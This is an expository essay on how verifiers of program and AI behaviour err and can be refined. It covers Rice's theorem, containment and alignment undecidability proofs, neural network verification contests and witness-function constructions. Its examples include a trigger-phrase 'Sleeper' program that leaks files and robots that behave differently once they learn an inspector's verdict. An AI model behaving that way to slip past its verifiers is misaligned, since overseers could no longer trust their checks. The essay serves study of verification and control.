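# Imprecise verifiers of AI behaviour and how far they can be refined

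## What a verifier of behaviour does and how it can err

A verifier is a procedure that examines a system and reports whether the system has some stated property. Given a program and the property "always terminates", it returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verifiers of ordinary software. The 2026 competition used 61 verifiers and 36,402 tasks for the language C alone. Verifiers for trained neural networks have had their own competition since 2020.

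Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory from the early 1950s, rules out any procedure that judges a property of behaviour correctly for every program, so every verifier must be wrong or undecided on some programs. *Witnessability of Undecidable Problems* (Ding and Zhang, 2023) proves a more encouraging result, that an algorithm can take the code of any such verifier that always halts and produce a program on which the verifier errs. Someone can then patch the verifier and run the algorithm again, and can repeat this indefinitely. It is much less clear how much this helps with AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules.

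### A trained system as a program

The trained part of an AI system is a long list of numbers called weights. The weights do nothing until ordinary code uses them to compute an output from an input, by multiplication and addition. Other code may turn some outputs into actions, such as sending an e-mail or making a web request, and may store notes that later come back as input. A learned system consists of the weights, the code that runs them, and any tools or memory the system uses. Someone with access to the system could write all of this down as one finite text of instructions and data, which is what computability theory calls a program.

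*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a verifier receives a network in one file, a property in another, and a time limit. The network might classify images of handwritten digits, and the property might be that changing a particular image by less than a set amount never alters its label.

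A behavioural property of a learned system depends only on what the system does, not on how it is written. Logicians call such properties semantic or extensional. Whether a system ever sends a file to an outside address is a behavioural property, because it depends on what the system does across all the inputs it could receive. Having fewer than a billion weights is instead a property of how the system is written, and a procedure that counts the weights properly will always check it correctly.

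Two systems that respond identically to every input have the same behavioural properties. If an engineer pads a network with a billion extra weights, all zero and connected to nothing, it behaves exactly as before. It still sends files if it did already, but it no longer has fewer than a billion weights, so having fewer than a billion weights is not a behavioural property.

The file-sending example is also a reason to judge the whole system and not just the weights: a language model without a mail tool emits text and cannot send anything. (Even weights, code and tools may not settle the matter, since hardware, users and the rest of the deployment environment also affect behaviour.)

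### Five programs and two verifiers

A verifier is sound if it is right whenever it answers that a system has the property. It is complete if it recognises every system that has the property. Both words are easier to hold on to with a small case. Take the property "never sends a file to an outside address" and five programs:

- Clock prints the time.
- Backup copies a file to another folder on the same machine.
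- Doubler takes a whole number from the user, doubles it, and sends a file to an outside address if the result is odd. Doubling a whole number never gives an odd result, so the file stays where it is.
- Mailer sends every file it opens to an outside address.
- Sleeper works like Backup until the user types one particular twelve-letter phrase, and then it sends the file out.

Clock, Backup and Doubler have the property. Mailer and Sleeper lack it.

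A cautious verifier reads the text of each program and accepts the program only if the text contains no instruction that opens a file or a network connection. Otherwise it returns "unknown". A lenient verifier runs each program once, on an everyday input, and accepts it unless that run sends a file off the machine.

| Program | Has the property? | Cautious verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
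| Clock | yes | has it | has it |
| Backup | yes | unknown (error) | has it |
| Doubler | yes | unknown (error) | has it |
| Mailer | no | unknown | lacks it |
| Sleeper | no | unknown | has it (error) |

The cautious verifier is sound but not complete. It fails to clear two harmless programs, Backup and Doubler, so somebody must inspect them by hand or do without them. The lenient verifier is complete, but it is not sound because it clears Sleeper. This is its only error, but a dangerous one, because a user who relied on the verdict would install a program that leaks files. Running more tests would hardly help, because only one of the about 95 million billion strings of twelve letters triggers the leak.

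Ding and Zhang have a compact way to write this down. Let P be the set of programs that have the property and Q the set that a verifier accepts. The imprecision of the verifier is the symmetric difference

P △ Q = (P \ Q) ∪ (Q \ P),

that is, the good programs it does not accept together with the bad programs it does. An "unknown" counts as a refusal to accept, so it is an error on Backup and no error on Mailer. The cautious verifier has imprecision {Backup, Doubler} and the lenient one {Sleeper}. Any member of the set is an imprecision witness, a particular program on which the verifier is wrong or needlessly undecided. By this count the lenient verifier is the better of the two, which is a warning about the count: it treats a leak and a delay as the same kind of thing.

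A verifier that accepts nothing is sound, since it never wrongly accepts a program, and its imprecision is {Clock, Backup, Doubler}. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and its imprecision is {Mailer, Sleeper}, so it makes as many errors as the cautious verifier. Both of these degenerate verifiers are useless because they give the same answer for every program. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, compares the first to a bank that stops all fraud by declining every card payment. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, but accepting many good systems while staying sound takes work.

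### What the errors cost

Meyer holds that a missed violation is generally worse than a false alarm, and for Sleeper that is plainly right. But he adds, from experience in program analysis, that "false alarms kill an analyzer". Developers who find the useful warnings buried among irrelevant ones stop reading any of them. False alarms that seem merely inconvenient can therefore be indirectly dangerous, because even a sound verifier gives no protection once people have switched it off.

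Verification competitions assign points to these errors. SV-COMP gives 2 points for a correct proof that a program has the property and 1 point for a correctly found violation. It deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. The neural network competition gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In both, "unknown" scores zero, so a tool that is unsure does better to stay undecided than to guess. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* also counts crashes, time-outs and exhausted memory as "unknown". These penalties are contest rules, not estimates of harm. The right ratio of penalty to reward may differ between a system that handles hospital records and one that sorts holiday photographs.

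Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, follows the definitions above, in which a sound verifier misses no violations and a complete one raises no false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier complete if it reaches a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time, so a complete verifier cannot answer "unknown". (Such verifiers can exist because a network of fixed size on a bounded range of inputs is far more limited than an arbitrary program.) In a talk abstract, Smaragdakis (2016) points out that people who analyse programs by running them typically call an analysis sound if it warns only of real bugs, while people who analyse the program's text call it sound if it catches every bug.

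Reversing the property also swaps "sound" and "complete", as Meyer shows with the example of code that can never run. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the tool exists to warn programmers about bad style, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes whatever it reports, the tool is unsound and the compiler will delete code that the program needs. A verifier is therefore sound only with respect to the property it is supposed to guarantee.

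### Counterexamples, and knowing that a verifier has erred

A counterexample is an input on which a system violates the property. It is a fact about the system, not the verifier, so an imprecision witness may or may not have one. Sleeper is an imprecision witness against the lenient verifier, and its counterexample is the twelve-letter phrase. Backup is an imprecision witness against the cautious verifier, but it never misbehaves and so has no counterexample.

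Anyone can check a counterexample by running the system on the input, but a verdict that no counterexample exists cannot be checked this way. When tools disagree about a network, the rules that Kaulen and colleagues report therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, and the organisers count the claim as correct only if the tool supplies an input that produces the violation.

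In the remaining case, every tool either accepts the network or gives up, and none finds a violation. In the toy example, the truth was known in advance because the programs were invented for the purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks typically lack a known correct answer for their hard instances, which makes an unsound "proof" difficult to detect. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is an attempt to supply such answers. Its developers trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, designed to be missed by the standard searches for bad inputs. If a verifier reports that the property is proven in one of these cases, the planted counterexample shows that it is wrong.

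### Three repairs that are easy to confuse

Refinement means changing a verifier, or the simplified model it uses, in response to an error someone has found. The definition covers two quite different activities.

One is to refine the verifier itself. When Backup is an imprecision witness, the crudest repair is to add it to a list of exceptions, which expands the accepted set from {Clock} to {Clock, Backup}. A better repair is to change the rule so that the verifier accepts any program whose text has no instruction that opens a network connection, even if the program opens files. The verifier then accepts Backup and every other program of its kind, including ones that nobody has written yet. Either way, the new verifier replaces the old one for every system it checks.

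The other activity is refining a simplified model of one system. Many verifiers work on a simplified model of a program because the real program has too many possible states to search. The classic account, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000), uses the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property that the light always returns to red. The simplified model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow in the real light, "go" can lead to itself in the model, so the model permits an endless run of "go" that never returns to red. That run is a spurious counterexample, an apparent violation that exists only in the simplified model.

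Their method repeatedly refines a simplified model that allows at least everything the real system can do. The verifier checks the property in this model. If the property holds there, it also holds in the real system, and the verifier stops. If the check finds a counterexample, the verifier tests whether the real system can follow it. If it can, the verifier reports the counterexample to the user. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier uses it to find which merged state was too coarse, splits that state, and starts again. The method would work the same way on Doubler. A model that ignores the values of numbers contains a path on which the file leaves, but a model that records whether each number is odd or even contains no such path.

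Clarke and colleagues prove that for finite programs and a certain class of properties, the loop always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. On a Fujitsu chip design that two existing checkers could not handle, the loop found a subtle error after three refinements. Some neural network verifiers work in a similar way. In the 2025 competition, the tool NNV searched for counterexamples by simulation, then tried a loose approximation of the network's possible outputs, then a tighter one, and where possible an exact calculation.

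That loop does not improve the verifier for the next system. A finer model of the traffic light does not help to verify a lift. Ding and Zhang make the same distinction, noting that the older method often refines the model for each program, while theirs refines the verifier. They also note that when a sound verifier fails to prove an arbitrary program correct, no general procedure can tell whether the program is incorrect or the verifier is too imprecise. They avoid this difficulty by building correct programs that the verifier cannot prove correct.

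A third repair is to retrain the system, leaving the verifier and the model unchanged. For Sleeper, the equivalent is to delete the instruction that sends the file. The lenient verifier's verdict is then true, but the verifier is no better than it was and will pass the next program like Sleeper. CORA, another entrant in the 2025 competition, can both verify networks and train them to be robust. A retrained network is a different program, however, so a proof about the old weights does not carry over to it. If the verifier is unsound, a better pass rate after retraining does not show much by itself, because the fault may have moved to inputs that the verifier never tries.

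### What proofs and experiments cover

Evidence on how far verifiers can improve comes from both proofs and experiments. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including programs that nobody has written. Undecidability proofs can rule out a perfect verifier, and proofs about refinement can show that correction never has to stop, or where it leads. Proofs don't cover anything outside their assumptions, and Smaragdakis warns that analyses proved sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically not sound for the full one. Experiments cover only the cases tried. Contests between neural network verifiers measure what current tools can settle within a time limit on a limited set of benchmarks, which the competing teams chose by vote in the main track of the 2025 competition. Test suites and audits of language models can establish that a system misbehaves, since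 one bad output is enough, but a clean result covers only the inputs tested. Measurements that run the same weights and code under different conditions also bear on the proofs, because the proofs assume that a program's text determines what the program does.

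## Undecidability proofs and what they rule out

A question is decidable if some procedure always terminates with the correct answer. A verifier that always terminates and is both sound and complete would make the property it checks decidable. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no such verifier exists for any property of behaviour, except those that every program has or that no program has. Writers on AI have since drawn conclusions from this result about containment, alignment and the ethics of robots, some of which go further than the proofs justify.

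### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns programs in a language that can express any computation, on a machine with unlimited memory. Each program computes a partial function, which means that on each input it either halts with an output or runs forever. Let P be the set of programs that have some property, and suppose that P meets two conditions:

- P is extensional: if two programs compute the same partial function, then P contains both or neither.
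- P is non-trivial: at least one program belongs to P and at least one does not.

Then P is undecidable. No program that halts on every input can say correctly, for every program p, whether p belongs to P.

The theorem fails if either condition is dropped. The property "has fewer than a thousand characters" is not extensional, and a verifier can decide it by counting. A verifier that always answers "yes" is exact for "either halts or runs forever", because that property is trivial. The theorem also depends on requiring a correct answer for every program. If the only programs were Clock and Mailer from the toy example, a two-line table would be an exact verifier.

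### The proof, with a forbidden string

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program p and input i, whether p halts on i. If some program H could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, D therefore halts exactly when H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong about D.

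Now let F be a forbidden string, such as an administrator's password, and take the property "never outputs F on any input". It is extensional, because it depends only on which outputs a program gives. It is non-trivial, because Clock has it and a program that prints F lacks it. Suppose that V is an exact verifier for this property. The following procedure would then solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program a and input i.
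2. Write the text of a new program t. On every input, t first runs a on i without displaying anything, and then outputs F.
3. Give the text of t to V.
4. If V answers that t has the property, report that a runs forever on i. If V answers that t lacks it, report that a halts on i.

If a halts on i, then t reaches its second instruction and outputs F, so it lacks the property. If a runs forever, t never reaches that instruction, so it outputs nothing and has the property. The report is therefore always right. The procedure also always terminates, because writing t only requires copying text, V always returns an answer, and the procedure never runs t. Turing showed that no such procedure exists, so V cannot exist.

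The argument uses only the facts that a program that runs forever has the property and that some program b lacks it. The argument also works for any other extensional property of this kind if t imitates b in its second step instead of printing F. A program that runs forever lacks some properties, such as "answers every question". For those, b should be a program that has the property, and the two reports in step 4 should be swapped.

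A verifier can still detect any harmful program by running it on more and more inputs for more and more steps until it outputs F. But if the program is harmless, the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop it.

### Containment and inner alignment

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*). In their model, as Fox describes it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), a machine receives the state of the world as input and acts on the world only through its program's output. Some outputs harm humans, and the model assumes a precise definition of harm. A machine is contained if it never produces a harmful output. Alfonseca and colleagues substitute harm for F and conclude that no procedure can decide for every machine whether it is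 contained.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about inner alignment, the question of whether a system really pursues the objective its designers specified. (Outer alignment is the question of whether they specified the right objective.) The peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* published the paper after a 2024 preprint titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. The paper assumes that outer alignment is solved, in the form of a computable judge J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. A verifier V receives the code of a model and of the judge, and must determine whether the judge returns "true" for the model's output on every input.

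Melo and colleagues then describe a model M′ that contains a copy of V and runs it on M′'s own code. (A program can obtain its own text, for instance by copying it from memory.) If V returns "aligned", M′ gives an output that the judge rejects, and if V returns "misaligned", M′ gives only outputs that the judge accepts, so V is wrong either way. The formal proof is a reduction from the halting problem, but as written it works only if a model that never answers counts as misaligned. For a property like "never outputs F", the reduction has to run in the other direction, as it does above. This is easy to fix, and Melo and colleagues don't claim any new mathematics. They write that the article "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI".

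### Whether safety depends only on outputs

In a preprint, Fox disputes that Rice's theorem applies to containment, on the ground that containment depends on more than input and output. Suppose a machine M never outputs a certain secret. A second machine writes the secret into its working memory, erases it, and then does whatever M does. Both machines compute the same function, but anyone who can watch the second machine's memory learns the secret. If containment requires preventing such leaks, the set of contained machines is not extensional, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

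Fox makes a similar case for intelligence and morality, because both seem to depend on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, people would have been less likely to call it intelligent. An autonomous bus with one second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car does not act morally if it deliberates for a minute. Fox conjectures that both traits imply a time limit, and proves that a non-trivial trait with a time limit is never extensional. He concludes that it remains open whether intelligence and morality are decidable.

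He is right that Rice's theorem does not apply directly, but a property that fails the theorem's conditions can still be undecidable. For the leak, if we count everything an observer can see as output, the property is extensional again and the theorem applies.

The program t needs a small change to handle time limits. Suppose the limit grows with the square of the length of the input. Let t′ run a on i for as many steps as the limit allows for the input t′ has received, then output F if a has halted and "OK" otherwise. t′ always answers in time, and it outputs F on some input if and only if a halts on i. A verifier that recognised exactly the programs that always answer in time and never output F would therefore solve the halting problem too. Fox's argument shows a gap in the published reasoning about containment, but the gap can be filled for properties like these.

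### Robots that run forever

Rice's theorem concerns programs that receive one input and are supposed to halt, but AI agents often work in a loop of reading, acting and reading again. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves an analogue of the theorem for such systems. It is a Utrecht University technical report on work presented at a 2021 conference, and a revised version was planned for the proceedings.

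Their robot repeats a cycle in which it reads signals s from its sensors, executes at most a fixed number of instructions, and emits a behaviour b, which may be to do nothing. The robot's behaviour is the set of all infinite runs (s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)… that it can produce, and the robot has a property if all of these runs satisfy it. The authors assume that properties are "regular", meaning that a run that violates the property still violates it if a period of idling is added at the start, and that if idling forever violates the property, so does any finite activity followed by idling forever. They also assume that the robot has a processor as powerful as a Turing machine or can reach one over a network.

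The proof spreads the halting computation over many cycles. If a robot that idles forever has the property, we can take a robot N that lacks it and build a robot that idles while running program a on input i, a few instructions per cycle, then starts to behave like N if a halts. Each cycle is short, and the robot violates the property exactly when a halts on i. If idling forever violates the property, as it might for a robot that looks after patients, we can instead build a robot that behaves well until a halts and then idles forever. For agents built on language models, a single pass through the network takes a fixed amount of computation, but running the network in a loop with a memory that can grow is enough to make such properties undecidable.

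Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads the robot's program, tests the robot on inputs of its choice for a finite time, and must then answer "yes" or "no". Assuming that the robot can observe the verdict, they construct one that violates the property after a "yes" and complies after a "no", so every verdict is wrong. Even a verifier that is not an algorithm and knows everything about the robot would fail, because the robot's behaviour depends on the verdict.

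The result depends on the robot learning the verdict, so it does not apply to an inspector who reports only to the robot's owner, though the earlier theorem still applies if that inspector follows an algorithm. In practice, however, the verdict may be hard to keep secret, because a robot put to work in a hospital can infer that it has passed. The result also does not apply to an inspector who may answer "unknown".

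### Accurate systems that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan treat the AI system as the verifier and prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. The system is a human-level reasoner if it has a non-zero chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve. The paper is in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a peer-reviewed conference on responsible computing.

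The simplest version of the proof uses a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A outputs that G always halts, G enters an endless loop. Otherwise G stops. An accurate A can never output that G always halts, because G would then loop. So A outputs something else, and G halts. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, but A can't output that result. G is therefore an imprecision witness for A.

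Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from halting to any non-trivial semantic property, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. They assume that A always terminates and that running A does not by itself give a program the property in question. They also relax accuracy to calibration, requiring only that A's probabilities be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

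The definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, because a system fails it if it misses a single self-referential program that a human can solve. The humans in the proof succeed because they assume that A is accurate, not because they reason better. Someone who does not assume this cannot use the argument to show that G halts, and a second AI system that did assume it could solve G as easily as a person. The paper notes that each such improved system fails on a new version of G. It also stresses that this is a worst-case result, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

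### Finite machines and Agarwal's trilemma

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking every question about them is decidable. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so a large enough computer could in principle follow every possible run. Melo and colleagues reply that the checking computer would have to be far larger than the one it checks, and that a still larger computer would have to check the checking computer.

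For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps, and anyone who trusts A has a short proof of this. But an accurate A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. So on finite machines, a task that is impossible in theory can become one that takes about as long as running the program.

Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, tries to cover ideal and finite systems together in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*. Agarwal treats a system as a function with parameters θ and counts it as aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ on some alignment measure, where δ is a stated tolerance. Agarwal's trilemma is that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

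One argument for the trilemma is computational. For architectures that can simulate any program, it relies on Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable. For ordinary feed-forward networks, it relies on the NP-hardness of checking certain properties, which means that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. Agarwal accepts that the part using Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Nor does any equally general result hold for fixed networks. For example, a single run is enough to check whether a network gives a positive output when every input is zero, which is a non-trivial behavioural property.

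Agarwal's other argument is statistical. For example, suppose a classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tests no input in that gap cannot tell them apart. More generally, n test inputs always leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1). If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of the gap, a sound verifier must reject aligned classifiers over a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

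The statistical argument holds only for verifiers that are limited to seeing outputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and instant. For verifiers that read the weights, the trilemma therefore depends on the computational argument, which concerns the worst case.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A sound verifier that pushes ranges of values through the network certified the property on up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive on the larger parts Agarwal tried, which covered 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical argument, but this verifier does not test individual inputs. It fails because the ranges it computes are too wide. The network also scored only 95% on a grid of test points,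 so it may violate the property somewhere in the region, in which case the verifier would be correct not to certify the whole region.

### All programs or this program

Verification is not hopeless just because no verifier is exact. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* comes close to concluding that it is. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any formal AI system expressive enough for general intelligence "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior", and so will be unpredictable.

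This step is flawed because undecidability applies to a question about a whole class of programs. As Fox emphasises, Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that can judge every program, but it may still be possible to settle the question for a particular program. Clock, for example, only prints the time, even if a programmer writes it in a language that can express any computation. For a single program the question is trivially decidable, because either the procedure that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, but people still need a proof to know which one does.

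Take any system of axioms that proves only truths and whose proofs a computer can check. There is a harmless program, meaning one that never outputs F, that cannot be proved harmless from those axioms. Suppose instead that every harmless program could be. Then a computer could check any program by searching for a proof of harmlessness and for an output of F at the same time, since one of the two would always turn up. This would be an exact verifier, which undecidability rules out.

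Undecidability can also arise for a single general-purpose agent. An agent that writes and runs code on request, idealised as having unlimited memory, is one fixed program, but a request can ask it to run any program. No procedure can therefore determine correctly, for every request, whether the agent will output F. This makes the distinction between all programs and one particular program more reassuring for components with a narrow job than for a system that runs whatever its users give it.

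The pessimistic conclusion has most force for someone who must give a yes-or-no verdict on any program a stranger sends in. Engineers decide what to build, and can avoid designs they cannot verify. Fox cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that the task is not to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. Many compilers already enforce this kind of restriction by rejecting programs that fail certain checks, including some harmless ones, and programmers rewrite their code until it passes. A developer can also supply a formal proof with a program, since checking a finished proof is decidable even where finding one is not. However, Fox worries that many of today's deep learning models are already black boxes, and that more powerful future systems may be so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space.

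### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it, and building only what can be assembled from these. Infinitely many models can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For example, each layer of a feed-forward network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts.

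Some properties can hold for every component and still fail for the assembled system. For example, one component might output the first half of F and another the second half. Neither ever outputs F, but a system that joins their outputs does. The proof therefore has to cover how the components are combined as well as the components themselves.

Their most practical suggestion is a filter that runs the judge on each output before release and substitutes a harmless default whenever the judge disapproves. For example, to guarantee that a system never outputs F, the filter compares each output with F and prints "no answer" if they match. The proof takes one line and holds for any model weights, provided that the model always halts and nothing bypasses the filter.

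Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorems rule out a general method for predicting whether a robot will ever misbehave. They say their results also rule out "ethical governors", software that stops a robot from acting unethically while it runs, but a governor does not need to make this prediction. It needs to recognise an unacceptable action when the robot is about to take it, and to have an acceptable alternative ready. Both are easy when the rule is to avoid a forbidden string, but a governor may not be able to do either for ethics, because a series of individually innocent actions can cause harm, and because stopping can itself be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. Melo and colleagues likewise say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

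They also warn that although a language model with a cap on its output length always halts, an agent that calls it repeatedly may not. They propose a counter, or an equivalent mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. Their claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable is too strong, because the program t′ always halts, yet no procedure can decide for every program of that kind whether it ever outputs F. The length of the input must be limited too. If inputs have at most L bits, a verifier can try all of them, but there are about 2^L, which soon becomes far too many as L grows.

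These methods can verify what engineers build around a trained network more readily than the network itself, because the network's weights are set by training rather than assembled from parts with known properties. A filter can guarantee that a password never leaves the system, but this does not show that the network is aligned in any wider sense.

### Errors on infinitely many programs

Rice's theorem allows approximate verifiers, but if a property meets the theorem's two conditions, any verifier for it that always terminates must err on infinitely many programs. If it erred on only finitely many, someone could list them in a table and reverse the verdict on each, producing an exact verifier, which the theorem rules out. No finite list of exceptions can therefore repair the verifier. Fox uses the same principle, that a finite change cannot make an undecidable set decidable, to show that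 some sets of machines remain undecidable although they are not extensional.

The argument also works if a procedure, instead of a table, recognises the errors. So no procedure can tell for every program whether the verifier is wrong about it, although Ding and Zhang prove that an algorithm can always produce some of the errors.

The errors can be infinite in number and still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only a thousand among the first million whole numbers. There are only finitely many programs of up to a given length, say a billion characters, so a table of correct verdicts for all of them exists in the mathematical sense. A verifier with that table would err only on longer programs. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but Rice's theorem allows for a verifier that is right about every program anyone will ever run, as well as one that is wrong about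 most of them.

The proofs also give little idea of which ordinary programs cause trouble. The programs they use are artificial, since t contains an arbitrary computation whose outcome may be unknown, and M′ and G contain the verifier that they defeat. The proofs don't show whether training ever produces systems on which a verifier fails in a similar way, or how often.

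## A proof that a verifier's errors can be computed and corrected

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable constructs a program that defeats a hypothetical exact verifier. Ding and Zhang apply the same construction to verifiers that exist. The result is a program that the verifier is wrong about, rather than a contradiction.

### Witness functions

Let P be the set of programs that have some undecidable property. A decidable approximation of P is any decidable set Q, even one that does not resemble P. Every verifier that always terminates provides such a set, which consists of the programs it accepts. The definition covers sound verifiers, complete verifiers, verifiers that are neither, and the degenerate verifier that accepts nothing. The verifier's errors are again the members of P △ Q.

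A witness function for P is a computable function w that turns the code of a verifier into one of that verifier's errors. If q is the code of any always-terminating verifier and Q is the set it accepts, then

w(q) ∈ P △ Q.

Ding and Zhang call P witnessable if it has such a function. The function may depend on the property, but the same function must work for every verifier of that property, regardless of the verifier's method or how badly it performs.

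Brute force does not provide a witness function. Listing all programs and running the verifier on each only separates the accepted programs from the rest. Because P is undecidable, no algorithm can tell in general which of those verdicts are wrong.

### The self-consulting program

The main idea is old. In a letter to *The Computer Journal* titled "An impossible program", Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had once given him a proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. He had forgotten the details, so he gave a short proof of his own, in which a routine applies the supposed halting test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

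Ding and Zhang start with the set K of programs that halt when given their own text as input. Let V be any verifier for K that always terminates, with "unknown" again counting as a refusal to accept. The witness is the following program W:

1. Read the text of a program x.
2. Run V on x.
3. If V accepts x, loop forever. Otherwise, print 0 and halt.

When W runs on its own text, it loops if V accepts W and halts if V does not. V is wrong about W in both cases, so W is in K △ Q. An algorithm can write W for any V by pasting V's code into a fixed template.

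The algorithm can also find the correct verdict on W without running W, which might never stop. It runs V on W once and reverses the answer. This works however unreliable V is, because W is constructed so that V's answer about it is wrong.

In an unpublished draft, the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1989) had already used a program like W against a halting checker that is sound but incomplete. He explained that the checker can't follow the same reasoning to conclude that the program halts, because the reasoning depends on knowing that the checker always terminates and is right whenever it reports that a program halts. It may be impossible to know this. Ding and Zhang's version does not require the verifier to be sound, so it also finds programs that a verifier wrongly accepts. They note that it resembles the older theory of productive sets, in which an algorithm finds a member of P missing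 from a given list. That theory only covers lists whose entries all belong to P.

### From halting to every behavioural property

Two further theorems extend the result beyond K. The first is that if P is witnessable, so is its complement, the set of programs that lack the property. Swapping the answers of a verifier for the complement gives a verifier for P, and the witness function for P then produces a program that the swapped verifier is wrong about. The original verifier is therefore wrong about that program too.

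The second theorem uses many-one reductions. A many-one reduction from P₁ to P₂ is a computable function f that always terminates, such that x is in P₁ exactly when f(x) is in P₂. Suppose that P₁ has a witness function w₁, and let V₂ be any verifier for P₂. An algorithm can find an error of V₂ as follows:

1. Write a verifier V₁ for P₁ that takes x, runs V₂ on f(x), and returns the same verdict.
2. Apply w₁ to the code of V₁, which gives some x on which V₁ is wrong.
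3. Output f(x).

V₂ gives f(x) the same verdict that V₁ gives x, and the correct verdict is the same for x and f(x). Since V₁ is wrong about x, V₂ is wrong about f(x).

The program t from the proof of Rice's theorem runs a program a on an input i and then outputs the forbidden string F. If i is the text of a itself, t never outputs F exactly when a is outside K. Mapping a to t is therefore a many-one reduction from the complement of K to the property "never outputs F", so that property is witnessable. Every other property covered by Rice's theorem has a similar reduction from K or its complement, so all of them are witnessable.

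A reduction from P₁ to P₂ normally shows that P₂ is at least as hard as P₁. By the theorem, it also converts a witness function for P₁ into one for P₂, so P₂ is witnessable too, however much harder it is. For example, an algorithm can find errors in any verifier for "halts on every input", even though that property would remain undecidable for an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem.

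### A sign analyser in five steps

Ding and Zhang illustrate the construction with a sign analyser, a tool that reads a program and reports the sign of the number it returns. The analyser reports "+", "0" or "−" only if the program always halts and always returns a number of that sign. It reports "top" if the program has no fixed sign or if the analyser could not work the sign out. They assume that the analyser is sound and always terminates.

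1. Turn the analyser into a verifier for the property "returns a positive integer on every input". The verifier answers "correct" if the analyser reports "+" and "unknown" otherwise.
2. Write a reduction r from K to this property. Given a program p, r writes a program r(p) that ignores its input, runs p on p's own text, and returns 1 when that run ends. Thus r(p) has the property exactly when p is in K.
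3. Combine the two into a halting verifier H. Given p, H writes r(p) and runs the verifier from step 1 on it. H answers "terminating" if the result is "correct" and "unknown" otherwise.
4. Write the self-consulting program W for H. Given a program, W loops if H answers "terminating" and returns 0 otherwise.
5. Apply the reduction to W. The program r(W) is the imprecision witness for the analyser.

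Suppose the analyser reported "+" for r(W). Then H would classify W as terminating, so W would loop on its own text and r(W) would never return. But a sound analyser cannot report "+" for a program that never returns. It must therefore report "top", so W halts and r(W) returns 1 on every input, yet the analyser cannot determine that this output is positive.

The program r(W) contains two copies of W, each with a copy of the analyser. When r(W) runs, it reconstructs its own text and runs the analyser on it. The construction doesn't depend on how the analyser works, so a different analyser would change only the code pasted into the template.

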